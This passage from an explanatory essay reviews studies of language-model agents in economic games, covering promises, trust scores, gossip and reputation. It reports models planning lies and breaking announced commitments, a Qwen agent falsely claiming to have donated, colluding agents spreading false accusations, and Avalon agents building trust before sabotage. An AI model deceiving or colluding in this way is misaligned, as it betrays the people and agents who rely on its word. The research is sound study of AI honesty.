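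Liu and colleagues estimate that honest players were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag if all the earlier reports were "stag" than if none were. But they didn't respond enough to protect themselves when four players in five were reversed. In that case they earned an average of 1.44, although they could have earned 2 by always hunting hare.

To measure the effect of lying, the experimenters would have to falsify a player's report without changing the player's move. Liu and colleagues leave that test to future work.

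## Mixed groups of language models that announce their plans

In the stag hunt, nobody gained when a model kept trusting a liar, but in other games a player who trusts too easily loses part of its payoff to another player. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such games with different language models as the players: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

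Five agents played the same game for ten rounds. At the start of each round, every agent wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then announced their intended actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements. After all five announcements, each agent chose its action in private. Once it had seen the results, each agent gave every other agent a trust score from 1 (certain to defect or lie) to 5 (reliably follows through), with a short explanation. Each agent saw its own scores and explanations again when it planned the next round. The instructions told the agents to maximize their own payoff.

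### The diner's dilemma

The clearest results come from a game in which five diners agree to split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the diner who eats it. An expensive one costs $8 and is worth $10. Each diner's payoff is the value of its dish minus a fifth of the bill.

| Other diners who order cheap | Payoff from ordering cheap | Payoff from ordering expensive |
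|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 5.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 4.40 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 3.20 |
| 0 | −1.80 | 2.00 |

A diner always earns 3.80 more by ordering expensive, but this lowers the payoff of each of the other four by 1.20, or 4.80 in total. If all five order cheap, each earns 3. If all five order expensive, each earns 2. If only one orders expensive, that defector earns 6.80 and the others earn 1.80 each.

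This is the same problem Susan and Roberto face, but with five players. A promise to order something cheap is no more credible than Roberto's promise of high effort.

### How often the models broke their word

The table shows how often agents did something other than what they had announced, in groups of five copies of the same model.

| | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's dilemma** | 97% | 27% | 98% |
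| **El Farol bar:** going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| **Fishing:** each catches up to five fish, but all get nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| **Volunteer's dilemma:** volunteers get 0; the others get 1 if anyone volunteers and −5 if nobody does | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| **Public goods:** each gives up to five tokens to a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally | 26% | 20% | 88% |
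| **Weakest link:** each earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 62% and Llama's from 10% to 99%. Shi and colleagues write that the same model ranged from 0% to 98.6%, but those two figures belong to different models.

A high rate of broken promises is a poor guide to how well a group did. GPT and Llama agents both broke nearly all their promises in the diner's dilemma. The GPT agents said they would order the cheap meal, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 each. The Llama agents said they would order the expensive meal, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 each, almost the highest average that five diners can earn. It is unclear why the Llama agents announced a selfish choice and then made a generous one.

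In the first round of the volunteer's dilemma, about 98% of Llama agents announced that they would volunteer, but none did, and all of them got −5. In this game, believing another player's promise can lead a player to break its own, because a player who is sure that someone else will volunteer does better by not volunteering.

### Planned lies, unnoticed lies and silence

Shi and colleagues call a broken commitment premeditated if the announcement already contradicted the private plan. In the diner's dilemma, almost all of each model's broken commitments were premeditated. They name GPT in the volunteer's dilemma as the one exception to the general pattern, with 4.5% of its broken commitments premeditated. Their detailed figures show three more cases below one half: Claude in the volunteer's dilemma (44%), GPT in the bar game (32%) and Llama in the fishing game (28%).

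The models wrote these plans on request, and as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, the plans may not show how a model reached its decision. The request also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

In a companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues found that when nobody asks models for a plan, they often break promises without mentioning it. The researchers tested nine models in the same six games, but for a single round. They assigned every announcement, including the model's own, and asked the model only for an action and a brief reason. On average, the models broke 56.6% of the promises.

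A model that ignored its assigned promises would have broken even more of them. It would have broken half in the three games with two options and five sixths in the three games with six, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7%. Seven of the other eight models had lower rates, and the smallest model, Qwen3-30B, broke only 29.4%. So even promises that the models had not chosen to make seem to have had some influence on most models' choices.

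The models also broke promises less often when doing so would hurt the group. When a model could raise its own payoff by breaking a promise, it did so 73% of the time if the others would not be hurt and 38% of the time if the gain came at the group's expense.

GPT-5.1 then rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most explanations showed little or no awareness that the model was breaking a promise. Brief explanations are weak evidence of what a model had noticed, but the contrast with the repeated games suggests that how much planning models appear to do depends partly on what researchers ask for.

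How often agents send deceptive messages also depends on whether they can keep quiet. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources and write to each other freely, with instructions that didn't mention deception or strategy. Even agents with fully aligned goals deceived others in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competing agents. But competing agents also withdrew from communication and hoarded resources, so the rate per message understates how much they concealed.

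About four fifths of the aligned agents' deceptive rounds were impulsive, whereas about four fifths of the competing agents' were premeditated. Fully aligned agents have no reason to mislead each other in Crawford and Sobel's model, so some of the impulsive cases may have been careless claims rather than attempts to gain an advantage. Fabrication became two to seven times as common late in the game, as the settlement's resources ran down.

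In 61% to 93% of the rounds in which agents planned to deceive, they withheld information and sent no deceptive messages. Agents can't do this in the announcement games, where each has to name an action and can hide its plan only by lying.

### Four patterns over ten rounds

Agents that played repeatedly could learn from earlier rounds, but they didn't all become more honest. The table shows the share of broken commitments in some groups of identical models.

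| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT, diner's dilemma** | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| **Claude, diner's dilemma** | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
| **Claude, public goods** | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| **GPT, public goods** | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| **Claude, fishing** | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% |
| **Llama, weakest link** | 72% | 52% | 12% | 10% |
| **GPT, volunteer's dilemma** | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

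Shi and colleagues distinguish four patterns in how lying changed over time. It stayed high in some groups, such as GPT's in the diner's dilemma, and fell quickly in others, including both public goods groups. It declined more gradually in the fishing game and the weakest link, and rose only among GPT agents in the volunteer's dilemma. They suggest that GPT was learning to take advantage of volunteers. If so, this didn't benefit groups of GPT copies, whose average payoff fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last.

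Trust generally rose where lying became less common. Claude agents' trust in each other rose from 1.00 to 2.92 in the diner's dilemma and from 1.00 to 4.19 in the public goods game. Trust among GPT agents, which kept lying in the diner's dilemma, stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2.

More honesty did not always mean more cooperation. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents earned 2.00 both before and after they stopped lying, because they kept ordering the expensive meal and now announced it truthfully instead of promising to order the cheap one.

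In the public goods game, the average payoff is 5 plus half the average contribution. Claude agents earned an average of 6.07 in the last round, so they contributed about 2.1 of their five tokens. GPT agents earned 5.03, so they contributed almost nothing, as they had announced. Over the ten rounds, Claude agents gave each other an average trust score of 3.20 and GPT agents 2.07, although both models broke their word at fairly similar rates. The scores may therefore have reflected generosity as well as honesty, but we can't tell which because the lowest score covers both lying and defecting.

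### One outsider at the table

Next, Shi and colleagues put one agent among four copies of another model and had it announce either first or last. These are the average payoffs per round in the diner's dilemma.

| Outsider | Other four | Outsider, speaking first | Others | Outsider, speaking last | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| **Llama** | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 | −0.10 | 2.67 |
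| **GPT** | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 | 6.31 | 1.82 |
| **Claude** | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 | 5.54 | 1.98 |
| **Claude** | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **GPT** | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.00 |

A lone Llama agent did badly when grouped with agents of either other model, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds. Speaking last widened the gap, though only slightly when the other agents were Claude.

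We can use Llama's average payoffs to work out how often it ordered the cheap dish. When the other four agents order expensive dishes, Llama earns −1.80 for a cheap dish and 2.00 for an expensive one. Its average of 0.82 when it spoke first among GPT agents therefore means that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds. When it spoke first among Claude agents, the share was about 52%. When it spoke last, the share was about 58% among GPT agents and 55% among Claude agents. In groups of its own copies, it ordered the cheap dish 99% of the time.

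GPT did not always take advantage of Llama. By the same calculation, a GPT agent that spoke first among four Llamas ordered the cheap option in about two thirds of rounds, while one that spoke last ordered the expensive one every time and earned 6.31.

The detailed figures for two Llama agents grouped with three GPT agents are hard to reconcile with the other results. They list earnings of 4.38 for each Llama agent and only 1.53 for each GPT agent, which would require the GPT agents to have ordered cheap about 90% of the time. Either someone swapped the labels, or adding a second Llama agent reversed who exploited whom.

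The gaps are large in the diner's dilemma because each cheap order saves every other diner 1.20, whatever they order. In any round, a diner who orders the expensive meal earns exactly 5 more than one who orders the cheap meal.

In the weakest-link game, by contrast, no player profits by promising effort and then holding back. A player that works less than everyone else lowers its own payoff as well as theirs. If it works harder than the least hardworking member of the group, its payoff falls by 2 for each extra unit of effort and nobody else gains. A lone outsider's average payoff never differed from the others' by more than 0.38.

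In the public goods game, however, the rules allow payoff gaps as large as in the diner's dilemma. Two players' payoffs differ by as much as their contributions do, so the gap can reach 5. The largest gap for a lone outsider was only 0.39. Exploitation of a Llama agent that spoke first among GPT agents was limited only because the agent contributed just 0.23 tokens more per round than they did.

Shi and colleagues also list the El Farol bar among the games with minimal payoff gaps, below 0.40, but their detailed figures show a much larger gap. A single Claude agent among four Llamas earned 7.40 when it spoke first and 8.55 when it spoke last, while the Llamas earned about 0.04. The Llamas almost always stayed home, which pays 0 whatever anyone else does, so Claude had the bar to itself and took nothing from them. A large payoff gap is therefore not by itself a sign of exploitation.

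### Does Llama believe what it hears?

Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Llama would then be close to a receiver that takes messages at face value. When the others promise to order cheaply, it would do so itself and end up paying part of their larger bill.

Llama's behavior among its own copies doesn't fit this well. Each agent ordered cheap even though the others had announced expensive. An agent that trusted those announcements would have expected to earn −1.80 by ordering cheap.

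The comparison between the two mixed groups also doesn't suggest that Llama followed the other agents' announcements. When Llama spoke first, the GPT and Claude agents ordered expensive practically every time, whatever they had announced. The GPT agents falsely announced cheap about 79% of the time. The Claude agents did so only 14% of the time and mostly said they would order expensive. If Llama followed announcements, it should have ordered cheap more often among the GPT agents, but it did so in 31% of rounds with them and 52% with the Claude agents. The Claude agents also earned more from Llama than the GPT agents did, so lying brought the GPT agents no visible advantage.

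Llama didn't claim to trust the GPT agents either. When it spoke first, it gave them an average score of 1.21 over the first five rounds and 1.77 over the last five.

The effect of speaking last is also hard to explain, because every agent sees all the announcements before it places its order, whenever it speaks. Shi and colleagues argue that Llama trusts the announcements, so hearing more of them before it speaks makes it easier to exploit. But speaking last changes only what Llama knows when it makes its own announcement, and what the others have heard when they make theirs.

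Some evidence supports Shi and colleagues. When Llama spoke first, its order matched a GPT agent's announcement 52% of the time. The rates above imply that the two would have matched about 39% of the time if they were unrelated. Among Claude agents, they matched 55% of the time, compared with an expected 49%. Llama may therefore have responded somewhat to announcements, but both the announcements and its orders could also have changed over the ten rounds for other reasons.

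Llama may instead have a habit of ordering cheap that weakens when others keep ordering expensive. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to vary only the announcements, at random. They could give Llama the same history and the same notes about the other players each time, but tell it in half the cases that all four have announced cheap and in the other half that all four have announced expensive. Llama should order cheap more often after the cheap announcements if it relies on the announcements, and equally often in both cases if it acts from habit.

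*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* comes closest to this test, because the researchers controlled which announcements each model saw. With five diners there were ten cases, since the model had announced either cheap or expensive and between zero and four of the others had announced cheap. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, ordered cheap in nine of the ten cases and GPT-5 in none, so the announcements made almost no difference to either. This favors habit as the explanation, although Llama 4 Maverick may behave differently. A single round also can't show how a model responds to a partner's record.

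Why Llama orders the cheap option matters to anyone who combines models from different companies. Telling every agent whether announcements are binding might protect Llama if it misinterprets them, but would change little if it orders the cheap option by default.

### Honest defectors

Shi and colleagues had GPT and Claude agents play the diner's dilemma together. In the first round, about 90% of the agents announced that they would order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, all of them truthfully announced the expensive meal. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0, while their payoffs stayed at about 2.00.

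This description fits one GPT agent among four Claude agents, but not one Claude agent among four GPT agents. When the Claude agent spoke first in that second group, it broke 44% of its announcements over the ten rounds, and the GPT agents broke 66% of theirs. If the lying had stopped by the fourth round, neither figure could have exceeded 30%.

This kind of honesty is easy to sustain because it requires no sacrifice. A diner who announces that it will order the expensive meal already wants to order it, and the announcement doesn't change what the others order. For the same reason, this honesty brings no joint gain, even though the diners have learned to predict accurately that the others will defect.

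A trust score that measures only whether agents keep their word can be high when they don't cooperate and low when they cooperate almost perfectly. Groups made up only of Llama agents had the highest payoffs of any single-model group in the diner's dilemma but the lowest average trust (1.07). When a lone Llama agent spoke first in a group of Claude agents, its average trust in them rose from 2.08 in the first five rounds to 3.27 in the last five, although it lost more with them than with any other partners. The Claude agents deserved a better score for honesty, but Llama still lost money whenever it ordered the cheap meal.

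A model may also report more or less trust than its actions show. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, paired copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3 and tried 24 ways of building trust between them. Some had the two models make small talk, some gave them a friendly conversation written in advance, and some used instructions to tell one model that it had a close relationship with the other. The researchers then measured trust by the model's answers to a psychological questionnaire, how much money it would invest with its partner, and how easily the partner could change its answer to a question.

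The questionnaire scores didn't predict behavior. Of the 15 correlations between the questionnaire's three scales and the five measures of investment and persuasion, 14 were negative, the lowest being −0.54, and the other was only 0.13. With 24 ways of building trust to compare, only two correlations were clearly different from zero. The evidence that reported trust is unrelated to behavior is therefore stronger than the evidence that the two are negatively related.

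Friendly talk nevertheless changed what the models did. After three exchanges of small talk, models abandoned their original answer to a contentious question about 16 to 18 percentage points more often than without small talk, even though the argument against that answer was identical. The small talk was unrelated to the question and gave the model no evidence that its partner was reliable. At higher stakes, however, the same friendly conversations made DeepSeek invest less.

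Buyl and colleagues built trust through conversation and stated relationships within a single session, with no record of kept or broken promises. Their results don't show how well scores based on such a record, like those in the diner's dilemma, would predict what a model does next.

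## Public records and gossip about broken promises

The Sanctioning Agents in Diplomacy punished players that had broken deals with them, which works only if the victim and the liar meet again. When partners change every round, the players a liar has already cheated can't punish it. The liar may still suffer if its next partner knows what it did, but that partner can learn this only from a public record or from what others say.

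### A record of kept promises

*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) studies a seller whose customers each buy once. Suppose Marta is a builder with a new customer every week. She learns whether good work will be cheap or expensive for her that week, announces high or low quality, and then chooses what to deliver. At the same time, the customer decides whether to trust her. He doesn't know her costs, only what she has just announced and whether she kept her word in each earlier week.

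| | Low cost, customer trusts | Low cost, customer doesn't | High cost, customer trusts | High cost, customer doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 1, 2 | −1, 0 | −1, 2 | −3, 0 |
| **Low quality** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

A customer does better by trusting Marta if he thinks she is at least as likely to deliver high quality as low. Marta always earns more in the current week by delivering low quality, so her promise of high quality is not self-committing.

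Customers think Marta may be honest or opportunistic. Both types want the same things and choose their announcements strategically, but an honest Marta always does what she announced. She differs from Sobel's friendly adviser, who shared the listener's interests.

Suppose a seller's costs are low three weeks out of four. If customers believe her, she can promise and deliver high quality in those weeks, announce low quality in the others, and earn an average payoff of 0.75 a week. A reputation for always delivering high quality can leave her with only 0.5, because she has to do good work even when it is expensive. Being known for keeping her word lets her adjust quality to her costs without having to explain them.

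But an honest Marta may never get that far. If customers believe that only an opportunist would promise high quality, they distrust anyone who does. Both types then announce and deliver low quality, customers never trust them, and Marta earns 0.

She could try to prove them wrong by promising high quality and delivering it anyway. That would lose her 1, since this week's customer wouldn't trust her. Next week's customer would see only that she had kept her word. He would have seen the same thing if she had announced low quality and delivered that, so he would learn nothing from her sacrifice. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a firm can also get stuck like this when customers see every past announcement and action.

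### Why some doubt helps the seller

Marta can escape this problem if customers think she can't always choose the quality of her work. Suppose that in 1% of weeks she is ill and can only do poor work, and in another 1% an inspection forces her to do good work. An honest Marta has to announce high quality in the inspection weeks, so customers can no longer assume that only opportunists announce it.

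If a customer still distrusts Marta's promise of high quality, he must think she is at least as likely to break it as to keep it. Later customers know that he had reason to expect a broken promise, so when they see that she kept her word that week, they think it more likely that she is honest. This can't happen indefinitely, because the probability can't rise above 100%.

In this example, we can calculate a limit on the number of weeks when Marta keeps her word but customers would distrust a promise of high quality. Let π be the probability customers assign to Marta being honest. Each of these weeks lowers 1/π by at least 0.01, the chance of an inspection. If π starts at 10%, then 1/π starts at 10 and can't fall below 1, so there can be at most 900 such weeks. With a 10% chance of an inspection, there can be at most 90.

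So a patient seller can accept early losses in return for a long period of trust. With the 1% chances, a sufficiently patient Marta earns at least 0.725 a week in every equilibrium under Fudenberg and colleagues' formula, close to the 0.75 she would earn if customers always believed her. An opportunistic Marta can earn at least as much, because she can imitate the honest type. The guarantee is less useful to a less patient seller, since 900 weeks is more than 17 years.

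The result also assumes that Marta can't alter her record. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a seller can easily erase bad entries. A patient opportunist sometimes cheats but still builds a good reputation, because customers can judge a seller by the length of its record as well as by the entries that remain.

### Gossip among language models

Customers can't consult a record unless someone reports what happened. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) left the reporting to the players in a system called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network).

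In the main game, nine agents, all copies of one language model, played 36 rounds. In each round, one agent could give up 1 point so that another gained 5. Each pair met only once, so no agent could repay a favor or take revenge. The recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Before choosing whether to donate, an agent could read all earlier messages and its own notes. The instructions told each agent to care only about its own points.

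A donor that refuses saves 1 point now. If others hear about it and refuse to help that donor, it loses 5 points the next time it is a recipient. Donating can therefore be worthwhile if δ is at least 1/5. If agents know which round is last, cooperation unravels from the end, as it did for Susan and Roberto.

The table shows how often agents donated. For the first three columns, the instructions described the game as continuing indefinitely. Unless a column gives another value, δ was 0.99.

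| | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, δ = 0.1 | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **o4-mini** | 0% | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 0% | 73% | 52% | 0% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0% | 69% | 4% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 36% | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat** | 0% | 94% | 27% | 0% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 0% | 94% | 24% | 54% |
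| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 8% | 60% | 50% | 0% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model. Zhu and colleagues classify the first four as reasoning models and the others as chat models. They conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them, while chat models often cooperate even without a benefit.

The first two models fit this description almost perfectly. GPT-4o Mini is the clearest example of the opposite, since it donated nearly every time in all three gossip conditions, whether or not a good reputation could benefit it. The other models are harder to classify. Kimi-K2 donated about half the time when the future hardly mattered, while two of the chat models never donated when they knew which round was last. Each figure is an average of only five runs, some of which differed greatly.

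Gossip worked in a similar way in a simulated market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers could save money by supplying low quality, and buyers could post reviews. When the sellers and buyers were copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99%. Buyers chose the more expensive customized product, which is worth buying only from a seller they trust, 95% of the time with reviews and 8% without.

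With reviews, Kimi-K2 sellers also supplied high quality 99% of the time, but buyers ordered the customized product only 38% of the time. These sellers earned an average of 0.76 per round, compared with 1.05 without reviews, although the difference could be due to chance. Like Marta, they could profit from honesty only if customers acted on it.

### Identifying and excluding defectors

To see whether gossip could protect a group, Zhu and colleagues added a greedy agent that never donated and never posted anything. Its victims named it in their messages, and one DeepSeek agent wrote that its repeated defection hurt everyone. Others read these messages and stopped donating to the greedy agent, so it received less help in games with 30 encounters than in games with eight. They excluded it gradually because they had to give it a chance before they had anything to report.

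Refusing to help a defector can damage an agent's own reputation. If the record lists only who donated and who didn't, the agent that refuses looks like another defector. A written message can explain why the agent refused.

Written messages also have a meaning that readers already know. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a single digit, 0 or 1, without telling the agents what the digits meant, o4-mini's donation rate dropped from 98% to 20% and Llama's from 94% to 10%. Telling every agent that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning raised o4-mini's rate to 99% and Llama's to 81%. Kimi-K2 donated at a rate of 56% and Qwen3 at 36%, both below their rates with written messages.

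### When the gossip is false

The messages in ALIGN are cheap talk, and a recipient that will never meet the donor again gains nothing directly from reporting accurately. Zhu and colleagues prove that honest gossip can sustain cooperation, but universal defection is also an equilibrium, for instance if everyone ignores the messages.

Some agents posted false messages without being told to. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating after he gave it nothing. A Qwen agent condemned a donor as a defector after he helped it, and advised others not to help him. The averages in the table include such errors, so cooperation can survive some false gossip.

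A second test added two colluding agents that never donated, praised each other and accused everyone else of defecting. With most of the eight models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the colluders. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents comparing the messages with their own experience. But these liars were fairly easy to catch, because any agent that was supposed to receive a donation from them saw directly that they didn't give one. An agent that helped others but lied about one rival would be harder to detect, and the experiment didn't include one.

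Letting donors describe their own actions was the most damaging change. Recipients still posted their messages, so the two accounts could conflict. The table compares donation rates with those in the main game and shows how often donors told the truth.

| | Donations, recipient reports only | Donations, both report | Honest self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
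| **o4-mini** | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat** | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 94% | 15% | 15% |

Cooperation collapsed in three of the eight models, though Zhu and colleagues emphasize that the other five kept cooperating. In the first round, one Qwen donor kept its point but claimed to have donated. It reasoned that nobody had a track record yet, so readers wouldn't know whom to believe if the recipient contradicted it.

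This reasoning was self-defeating in a group of copies of the same model. None of the Qwen agents ever donated, so they all earned 0, compared with an average of 1.39 points per round when only recipients reported. Llama's donation and honesty rates were both 15%, which is what we would see if it always claimed to have donated, in which case its reports no longer carried any information about whether it had.

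### Records compared with contracts

ALIGN groups consisted of copies of one model. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixed six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and compared several ways of sustaining cooperation. The models played four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game, in which selfish play leads to a poor result for everyone.

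In one condition, the same players met repeatedly. In the other two, partners changed every round. In one of these, players saw a record of only their partner's recent actions. In the other, they also saw the recent actions of their partner's earlier partners, which can help a player tell a justified refusal from an ordinary defection. In all three conditions, there was an 80% chance of another round, and players saw the last three rounds.

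The remaining two conditions let players bind themselves in a single game. A contract specifies payments that depend on what the players do. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2, the defector keeps 1 and the cooperator gets 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

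A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates the decision to it, following a plan that everyone can read. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The second column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

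| | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Single game, no help** | 7% | 2% |
| **Same partners repeatedly** | 59% | 99% |
| **Changing partners, partner's record** | 32% | Not tested |
| **Changing partners, longer record** | 23% | Not tested |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators worked best, but they aren't a substitute for honest talk, because the simulation enforced them and nobody had to trust a promise. Contracts did better than mediators at first, largely because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model didn't consistently delegate to mediators. That difference disappeared once selection favored more successful models.

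Changing partners reduced the gains from cooperation by about half or more. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the percentages average only four games and have wide margins of error, about 14 points for the same-partner condition. In theory, all these arrangements can sustain full cooperation by the same strict standard, except the shorter record, which meets a slightly weaker one.

Records may have helped so little because the models didn't reward good ones, which removes much of the reason to earn one. The models did punish bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

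Many records were also bad from the start. In the public goods game and one other, most models defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round with changing partners. A player who retaliated against them got a bad record too. The longer record should have made such retaliation easier to recognize, yet the models cooperated slightly less when they had it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories poorly.

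These results look much worse than ALIGN's, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that gossip is better than a plain record. ALIGN agents played with copies of themselves, placed more weight on the future, and received hints about how to find an equilibrium. When Zhu and colleagues removed the hints, the average changed little, although Llama's donation rate fell from 94% to 58%. A direct test would give the same mixed group of agents a list of past actions in some games and written messages in others.

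### What players remember from earlier games

A record of past behavior helps only if it predicts future behavior. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) tested how language models use their memories in Avalon, a game in which past behavior often doesn't predict future behavior.

In the five-player version, three players are good and two are secretly evil. All five vote on who goes on each of up to five missions, and an evil player on a mission can anonymously sabotage it. Good wins if three missions succeed, unless an evil player can then identify Merlin, the good player who knows who is evil. Players get new random roles each game.

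Five copies of GPT-5.1 played 50 games in a row under fixed names. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote notes about themselves and each other. In the next game, each copy received its last three self-assessments and all its notes about the other players.

The notes described how players behaved in each role. Agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when he had been good and never when he had been evil. They called him "subtle" 16 times when he had been evil and 12 times when he had been good. The agents already knew the roles when they wrote the notes, so these differences are weaker evidence of insight than they seem. In later games, the agents cited past behavior 105 times to justify their choices.

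Reputation affected whom players chose for missions. After 20 games, Ellawela counted the favorable words in each player's notes. Over the next 30 games, the two players with the most favorable words, Alice and Diana, went on missions 46% more often than the two with the fewest. Excluding players' choices of themselves reduced the difference to 38%. But each group had only two players, so some of the difference could have come from the roles they happened to draw.

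Because roles were random and all five players were copies of the same model, Alice's good reputation did not predict whether she would be evil in the next game. Some agents noticed this. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn an evil role, and Eve suggested avoiding familiar pairs.

Memory may still have helped the good players recognize how others behaved in each role. In matched sets of 60 games with five to ten players, the evil side won 40 games when the agents had memories and 48 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

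Evil players could also build trust within a single game by letting early missions succeed and sabotaging a later one. They did this in 9 of 12 games when the model had a medium or high reasoning budget, and in 27 of 76 other five-player games with a low budget. The 12 games are a small sample, but the senders in Paris succeeded with the same tactic. A successful mission looks the same whether the players on it are loyal or waiting to sabotage a later one, so the record can't expose evil players until the first sabotage.
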